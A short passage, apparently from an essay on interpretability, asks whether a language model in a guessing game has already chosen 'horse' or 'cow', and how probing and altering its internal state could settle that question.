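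"Horse" and "cow" both fit the model's earlier answers, and it could stay consistent to the end of the game just by rereading them. If its internal activity favoured neither animal before we asked, there was no fact about which one it had picked. If a probe had already pointed to the horse, and altering that internal state changed the model's later answers, it would have picked the horse all along, and "cow" would have been a slip.
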